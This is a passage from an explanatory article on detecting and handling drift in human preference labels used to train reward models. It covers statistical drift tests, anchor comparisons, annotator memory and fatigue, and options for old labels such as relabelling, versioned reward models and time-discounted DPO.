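Sometimes a developer has good reason to select comparisons by label. For instance, if annotators rarely chose a refusal, a random sample would include hardly any comparisons where they did. Donoghue and Sgammato test a correction that works however the papers are selected, provided that a second rater scored some of them the first time.

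The analyst takes all papers to which the first rater gave a particular score, say 2. Some of them received their second score on the first occasion and others on the second occasion. Luck in the first score affects both groups equally, so any systematic difference between their second scores must come from the change of occasion. The analyst repeats this for each first score and combines the results. In the version that performed best, the combined statistic is

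E = Σ wₖ (x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ² sₖ²)

For papers with first score k, x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the average second scores on the two occasions, sₖ is the standard error of their difference, and wₖ is the share of all first-occasion papers that received score k. If nothing has changed, E approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

For preference labels, the developer needs pairs that two annotators judged in March. In the last row of the table above, McNemar's test detected no change. Suppose the developer also has 400 pairs with two March labels, 200 whose first label favoured the longer response and 200 whose first label favoured the shorter one. In both groups, the second March label favours the longer response 60% of the time and the September label favours it 50% of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the correction recovers this ten-point change and gives an E of about 2.8, which would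 occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

Donoghue and Sgammato compared the methods in 78,750 simulated settings, running each one 1,000 times. They varied the number of papers from 50 to 1,000, the way of selecting them, the number of score levels, and how much the raters' severity and their ability to tell papers apart had changed. The ordinary paired test kept its false alarm rate under control only with the proportional design. Its rate was far too high with the balanced design and usually in between with the mixed design. The corrected tests averaged false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2% under every design. Nearly all of the few settings with noticeably higher rates had only 50 papers.

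The best corrected test detected real changes in 79% of runs on average. That figure is less useful to a developer than it seems, because detection depended mostly on the size of the change in severity, and the simulated changes were large, equal to half or a whole standard deviation of the papers' quality. Changes only in the raters' ability to tell papers apart were hard to detect with small samples, and McNemar's test has the same weakness with decisiveness. A version of the test that used only the order of the scores did almost as well as the one that used their averages. This choice hardly matters for preference labels, which have only two values.

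### A small case with hidden repeats

One study that used repeats is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), which examined how often papers on language technology use the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples without knowing their source and marked each as annoying or legitimate, or said they were unsure. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early examples came back later under new identifiers, mixed in with the rest.

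The first annotator gave the same label as before to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. For these changes to and from "annoying", the exact McNemar test, which suits such small counts, gives p-values of 1 for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second.

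Finding only two reversals is weak evidence of stability, because the exact p-value cannot then be lower than 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six reversals, all in the same direction. Eighty repeats are too few when the label of interest is rare.

The second annotator found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The annotator may have become easier to annoy between the two days, or the second batch may have contained more annoying sentences. The repeats could not distinguish between these explanations because each seems to have come from the same batch as its original. Showing 40 sentences from the first batch again during the second would have directly tested whether the annotator had changed.

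Annotators' own sense of drift is a reason to run a test, but it can't replace one. The first annotator grew more annoyed by the phrase as the work went on, but their rate for 2026 papers was almost the same in both batches, at 11.5% and 11.6%. In a later session with other sentences it was 17.9%, so their sense of drift may have been right in the end.

These were judgments of single sentences, so they are closer to "both are bad" votes than to choices between two responses.

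### Separating a change of standard from a change of annotators

Repeating old pairs rules out a change in the responses as the cause of a reversed preference, but if new people judge the pairs, the reversal could still come from the change of annotators. To separate the causes, a developer can mix old and new pairs in one queue and give it to both returning and new annotators.

Suppose annotators chose the longer response 60% of the time in March and 75% of the time in September, when half of the labels come from new annotators. Suppose also that the people who have since left judged like those who stayed. The mixed queue might give these results:

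| Comparison | Longer response chosen | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Returning annotators on old pairs, March and September | 60%, then 66% | A change in their standard |
| Returning and new annotators on old pairs, both in September | 66% and 74% | A difference between the two groups |
| Returning annotators in September, on old and new pairs | 66% and 71% | The effect of the new prompts and responses |

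The last combination, new annotators on new pairs, comes to 79%, so the gap between the groups is eight points on both kinds of pair. Because new annotators give half of the labels, they account for four points of the overall 15-point rise. The change of standard accounts for six and the new responses for the remaining five. If the gap had been eight points on old pairs and 20 on new ones, these effects could not simply be added, and the developer would know that the groups disagree mainly about something in the newer responses.

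When Chen and colleagues made similar comparisons on Chatbot Arena, only 6% of identifiers had been active for at least a month, although these cast 29% of the votes on unchanged models. The direct check, which compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models, used only 1,292 identifiers. People who stay may differ from those who leave, so the developer should compare returning annotators' labels with their own March labels rather than with everyone's.

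Returning annotators have also gained experience since March, and it is hard to separate the effect of practice from that of time. On Chatbot Arena, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes within the same identifier fell from 1.90 points to 1.50 after controlling for how many votes that person had already cast, so practice on the site explains at most part of the rise. A preference project could compare returning annotators who worked all summer with those who took the summer off. New annotators may differ from returning ones only until they have learned the guideline, so it is worth testing them again after a few weeks.

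The other responses in an annotator's queue can also affect how they judge an old pair. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people called milder faces threatening once threatening faces became rare. Similarly, a response that seemed polite in March may seem curt in September because the responses around it are now more polite. This changes the labels, but the change might disappear if the earlier mix returned. To check, the developer could give some returning annotators the old pairs in a queue that imitates the March mix. If their choices return to the March pattern, the cause is the mix, not a lasting change in their standards.

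### Whether annotators remember the pairs

An annotator who remembers an old choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide a change of standard. Explicit memory for such choices seems to be poor, since participants in Wu's experiment missed most of the swaps. But some of their explanations still described the response they had originally chosen, so they had retained something. Wu also cites experiments in which people misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

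Months of other work should weaken annotators' memory of the old comparisons, and so should reversing the positions of the two responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined a long delay with reversed order when it asked people again how similar two responses were. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. For preferences, the developer should randomise the order, because some people favour the response on the left, and always reversing the order would make that habit look like a change in preference. New annotators can also serve as a check because they have never seen the old pairs. If returning annotators give the same labels as in March while several groups of new ones all differ from those labels in the same direction, one possible explanation is that the returning annotators remember their earlier answers.

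### Anchors that annotators recognise

If the same 400 pairs are repeated every month, annotators will start to recognise them, and a vendor may learn which answers the developer expects. Either could then apply the old standard to the anchors and a new one to everything else. Drawing a fresh random sample of old pairs each time largely prevents this. A collection as large as Meta's for *Llama 2* would never run out of old pairs, and 400 anchors would have been less than 0.2% of its last weekly batch.

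The style of older models is harder to hide, because their responses may be obviously weaker than the ones around them. The developer can at least avoid giving annotators a reason to treat the anchors differently. Annotators should not lose pay for disagreeing with an old label, as they would for missing a gold question, because the test is meant to measure those disagreements.

### Anchors that are too easy to move

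A drift test needs close pairs, although developers naturally want reliable anchors and clear preferences are more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (59%). With ten people, the difference could be chance. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their model, which makes sense when the aim is a clean test set.

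In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, new weights moved the margin from 0.4 to −0.6, and judges went from choosing the more accurate response 60% of the time to 35%. The same one-point shift on a pair with a margin of 4 lowers the preferred response's share only from 98% to 95%. With 400 anchors of each kind, the net change would be about 98 choices on the close pairs and 12 on the clear ones, giving McNemar statistics of about 45 and 5, respectively. Close pairs are therefore better anchors, even though more than half of their labels would reverse. The best close pairs are those where the criteria conflict, rather than those where the two responses are nearly identical.

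### New kinds of response

Old pairs can only test criteria on which the old responses differ. If models in March never cited sources, repeating the March pairs won't reveal that annotators have started to reward citations. Stable results on short chat answers also don't show that people still judge long reports the same way. The developer can address this by adding new anchors over time, repeating some March pairs in June, some June pairs in September, and so on, so that each set tests the standard on fairly recent responses.

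The estimates then form a chain, and their errors accumulate. With 400 pairs and a quarter of the labels reversing, each link has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Over four links the standard error is five points, so a slow change of six points in a year would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Repeating some of the original March pairs at every stage gives a direct comparison across the whole year, though only for the older kinds of response.

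### Consistent about the wrong thing

A whole workforce can misread a guideline and still pass a consistency test, just as a single annotator can by always reading "helpful" as "informative". If annotators misread the guideline in March and still misread it in the same way in September, the anchors will show no change.

That result would be correct, because anchor comparisons test whether a standard has changed, not whether it was right. Finding a shared misreading requires other methods, such as interviews in which annotators explain how they understand each criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that two otherwise comparable groups answer differently. If the developer then corrects the misreading, many anchor labels will reverse at once, as in the earlier example of the guideline on refusals.

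## What to do with old labels once standards have moved

Even when an alarm is correct, the developer still has to decide whether the new standard is better than the old one, worse, or only different. That decision comes first because the same labels need opposite treatment depending on whether the developer adopts the new standard or restores the old one.

### Better, worse or only different

Sometimes the new standard corrects a misunderstanding, as in the earlier example of the refusal guideline. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to users in other countries. If the developer points this out and the annotators stop favouring those replies, the new labels are better than the old ones.

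Fatigue makes labels worse, but its effects can look like better judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the choices of 404 people who were asked which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. When they saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average. Some also relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should not learn from the change, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later choices are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, even when researchers follow the same person over time.

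A change in taste doesn't make labels better or worse. For example, annotators who once liked emojis may come to prefer plain text, and neither preference is a mistake.

Different people can judge each case. The people who wrote a guideline can say whether annotators have misread it. To test for fatigue, a developer can give annotators a week off and then have them repeat some comparisons. If their earlier choices return, tiredness is the likely cause. A change in taste is harder to judge because the developer has to decide whose taste counts, and the annotators are only a stand-in for users. At Meta, Nie and colleagues acted on evidence from users when they changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, after emojis surged in one version of their model and user engagement fell.

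People's judgements after acting on an answer are another kind of evidence. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations a second time. Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking the outcome rather than to the passage of time. The result is weak, given so few people and a p-value of 0.045 on one of several questions. But the method suits the problem, because better agreement with users' second ratings is some reason to prefer a new standard.

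Always restoring the old standard is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose personal assistants keep a model of their values and pull them towards it. If the pull stays strong while circumstances change, the user adapts too slowly, which the paper calls value lock-in. The simulation assumes this pull and does not measure it in real users. The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. For a developer, that would mean giving weight to both old and new labels, but the argument doesn't specify how much.

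### Discarding the old labels

The simplest option is to discard all the old labels. This removes the pairs whose verdicts have reversed, but it also removes labels that are still valid, and these are the majority when only the weight of one criterion has changed. If the standard in Meta's *Llama 2* collection had changed just before the last three batches, discarding everything earlier would have removed about 780,000 of the 1.4 million comparisons.

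Whether dropping the old labels improves the estimate depends on how far the standards have moved. Take one kind of pair with equal numbers of old and new labels, and suppose the share choosing the first response has moved from 30% to 36%. The pooled share is 33%, which is three points below the current share but has less random error than the new labels alone. Using only the new labels gives a smaller expected squared error once there are more than about 130 of them. If the share has moved from 80% to 30%, using only the new labels gives a smaller expected squared error with as few as two of them.

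Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, found that giving old ratings less weight, a milder step than discarding them, can still make predictions worse. Koren predicted film ratings from more than 100 million that Netflix customers had given over six years. Predictions improved as the reduction in weight became smaller and were best with no reduction, although customers' tastes and use of the scale had changed. Customers' old preferences largely persisted, and old ratings helped to show which films appeal to the same people. Each customer had rated few films, so every rating was valuable. A reward model pools labels from all its annotators and is less short of data, except on rare kinds of prompt.

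Developers have often kept all their old labels, even when they expected drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) warned of "labeler drift", and the researchers put a recurring type of comparison into most batches to watch for it. They still trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far.

Nie and colleagues report that pooling old and new labels worked at Meta. Between September and December 2024, they trained four successive reward models, each on all the data up to a new batch. On one type of data, the model trained through November ranked 61.9% of the December pairs correctly, and adding the December labels raised this to 74.2%. Accuracy on the September pairs rose from 72.5% with the first model to 74.2% with the last. They credit keeping the guidelines nearly constant. The results show that pooling did no harm, but the standard may still have changed,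 because a large reward model can learn a different standard for each batch without conflict if the responses in each have a recognisable style.

### Relabelling a sample

Relabelling shows which old labels still hold. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this for content moderation. When a policy changes, experts relabel a trusted set of items under the new policy. Pinterest keeps both sets of labels, each tied to a fixed version of the policy, and counts how many items changed verdict. It then tests its moderators and AI systems only against the new labels.

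A developer can relabel a random sample of old comparisons under the new standard to see which kinds have changed. If only pairs containing a refusal have changed, and they make up 2% of a collection the size of Meta's (1.4 million pairs), only about 28,000 pairs need new labels. This works only if someone can apply the new standard reliably. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish verdicts changed by the new standard from the reversals that occur anyway when people judge a pair twice.

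Updating old labels mainly takes experts' time. Mu and colleagues avoid much of this work by using written rules, rather than preference labels, for the parts of a safety standard that people can spell out. A language model checks each response for simple properties, such as whether it apologises or criticises the user, and a formula turns the results into a reward. When the policy changes, the developer edits the rules. They labelled only 518 responses by hand to tune the checks. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. It works for rules like "do not judge the user" but helps little when tastes change in ways that nobody can put into words.

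### Keeping both standards in one reward model

A developer can also keep all the labels and tell the reward model which standard each one follows. In the simplest version, the score of response A is

score(A) = r(A) + v · δ(A)

where v is 0 for labels made under the old guideline and 1 for labels made under the new one. The function r holds what the two standards share, and δ holds the difference. With a penalty that keeps δ near zero unless the new labels require otherwise, old labels continue to inform every judgement that hasn't changed. The choice is also reversible. If the developer later decides that the new standard was only fatigue, they can set v back to 0.

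This assumes that the developer knows when the standard changed. If the change was silent, they must estimate the date, for example by change-point estimation. The new labels also need to cover some old kinds of response, which anchor comparisons provide. Otherwise the reward model cannot distinguish a new standard from a new style of writing.

Koren used a richer model of this kind for Netflix, with separate terms for changes over time in each customer's generosity, each customer's taste and each film's popularity. Its predictions were the most accurate reported on that data up to then. The average rating also jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004, which lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute to a new interface. A single correction from that date onwards would remove most of such a change.

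### Retraining annotators to the old standard

If the old standard was right, the developer can try to bring annotators back to it. Exam organisations do this routinely. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes calibration sets, which test whether raters understand the scoring rules and can apply them at every score level. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, organisations commonly mix the equivalent of gold questions into the ordinary work. They then retrain or dismiss raters who disagree too often with the experts, or rescore those raters' work.

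Retraining raters seems to help modestly. Choi and Wolfe (2020) found in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* that an extra training session raised raters' accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%. The effect was smaller on the essays used to monitor their actual scoring, apparently because calibration had already kept out less accurate raters.

Retraining annotators to the old standard keeps the old labels usable, but the developer must relabel or leave out any labels collected during the drift. It also works only if the old standard can be taught. Annotators can learn not to reward a hotline number, but telling them to enjoy emojis again would produce labels that reflect obedience to the guideline rather than preference. Tian and colleagues add that a global workforce is costly and slow to retrain.

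### Discounting old labels automatically

All of these options begin with a decision that something has changed. Non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, needs no such decision. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time:

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The aim is to learn the scores at the present time T. Older labels may follow different scores, so each label's loss is multiplied by a weight that falls with its age:

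loss = −γ^age · log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the newest labels have an age of zero. NS-DPO applies these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. When γ is 1, NS-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

A label loses half its weight after log(0.5)/log(γ) steps. At γ = 0.95, that is about 13.5 steps, or about three months if a step is a week and less than two weeks if a step is a day.

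In the earlier example, annotators at first chose a long response over a brief one 80% of the time, and later only 30%. Suppose the labels were collected over 100 steps, with the same number at each step. The table shows the win rate a model would learn for the long response.

| When the standard changed | New standard's weight without discount | Learned share | New standard's weight at γ = 0.95 | Learned share |
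|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps ago | 50% | 55% | 93% | 34% |
| 20 steps ago | 20% | 70% | 65% | 48% |
| 10 steps ago | 10% | 75% | 40% | 60% |

With the discount, the model switches to preferring the brief response within 20 steps of the change, whereas without it the model still prefers the long response in every row.

### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues prove a limit on NS-DPO's regret, the gap in expected reward between the language model it produces and the best one for present preferences. The limit is roughly proportional to

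d · √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features that determine the scores, and B is the total amount by which the true preferences moved. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences never change. The limit shrinks as data accumulates only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. A standard that slides at a constant speed for ever fails that condition.

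The proof covers models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, which is much simpler than a full language model. It also requires enough labels at every step and a known upper limit on B, which the developer needs in order to set

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

In the paper's simplest simulation, the preferences move by a known amount, and this formula gives a γ of about 0.94. With real annotators, nobody knows B, but the choice of γ was not critical in that simulation. Accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

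### Experiments with drift that the researchers made

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a language model, Llama-2-7b-chat, using drift they created by changing the source of the labels over 100 steps. They then measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs according to the final standard.

In one experiment, the labels followed Americans' answers to questions about global issues for the first third of the time steps, then shifted gradually to the answers of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The researchers also tried adding the time step to each prompt in DPO, a crude form of the version variable. This helped very little, so a reward model may need more than a date in its input to learn what changed.

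In another experiment, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model to a second after half, two thirds or four fifths of the steps. The researchers varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO's advantage was greatest, up to 20 percentage points, when the switch came late and most labels had reversed. When 70% or fewer had reversed, the two methods did about equally well. A third set of labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO did better by more than ten points when this shift was gradual.

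These changes are much larger than the six-point shift in the earlier sections, so the results provide little evidence about a drift that small. In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer facing a silent change doesn't know. A switch at step 81, for example, gives a γ of about 0.76 and a half-life of only 2.5 steps.

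### When the newest labels are the wrong ones

Discounting assumes that the newest labels are the right ones, as Son and colleagues openly state. If annotators had moved from rewarding safety to rewarding helpfulness regardless of harm, NS-DPO would have adapted to that change just as readily. If the final ten steps come from exhausted annotators, discounting gives their labels 40% of the weight instead of 10% (last row of the table), so the unwanted standard affects the language model sooner and more strongly. Keswani and colleagues therefore consider reweighting suitable for legitimate changes and recommend noise-resistant methods for other changes.

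Discounting old labels does little harm when preferences are stable. NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on data without drift, so a developer who suspects a change could use it as a precaution. Once a bad period ends, its influence also fades with the same half-life. But discounting reduces precision. With γ at 0.95, a weighted average over 100 equal steps is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 39, and collecting for longer never raises the precision above that of 39 steps. This loss made no visible difference with 10,000 labels and one model, but Koren's results show that it can matter where data is scarce.

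Developers can use a detector to find out whether the standard changed and roughly when. Once they have accepted the present standard as the target, they can use discounting to decide how much old labels should count. Discounting raises no alarm, so a developer who relies on it alone may adopt a new standard without noticing the change. The two methods work well together, so a developer can discount by default, keep a frozen reward model outside the process to detect change, and suspend the discount after an alarm until someone has judged the new standard. Son and colleagues also suggest centring the weights on an earlier date, so that labels count less the further they are from it in either direction. A developer could then train towards the March standard if that turns out to have been the right one.

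### Newer approaches

Later work mostly looks for ways to adapt without retraining or without forgetting. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a reward model a few recent choices as examples, from which it infers the current standard. The paper proves that adding response time, meaning how long a person took to choose, makes it possible to recover the right scores. A faster choice suggests a larger gap between the two options' scores. Public preference datasets seldom include response times, so developers would have to start recording them.

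The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that fits current preferences but penalises the model for departing from behaviour that developers approved earlier. This penalty works against discounting old labels, and it slows the spread of welcome corrections as well as unwanted shifts.

The same problem arises when a personal assistant serves a single user. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether 25 language models could keep track of a user's preferences over a long history. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by 2.7 points on average. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

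The main obstacle is still the lack of public data that follows the same people as they judge AI responses over months. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which adapts reward models to individual users, assumes that each user's preferences stay fixed and notes that existing benchmarks mostly offer static snapshots. Without longer-term data, researchers have to keep constructing the drift that their methods are meant to handle.
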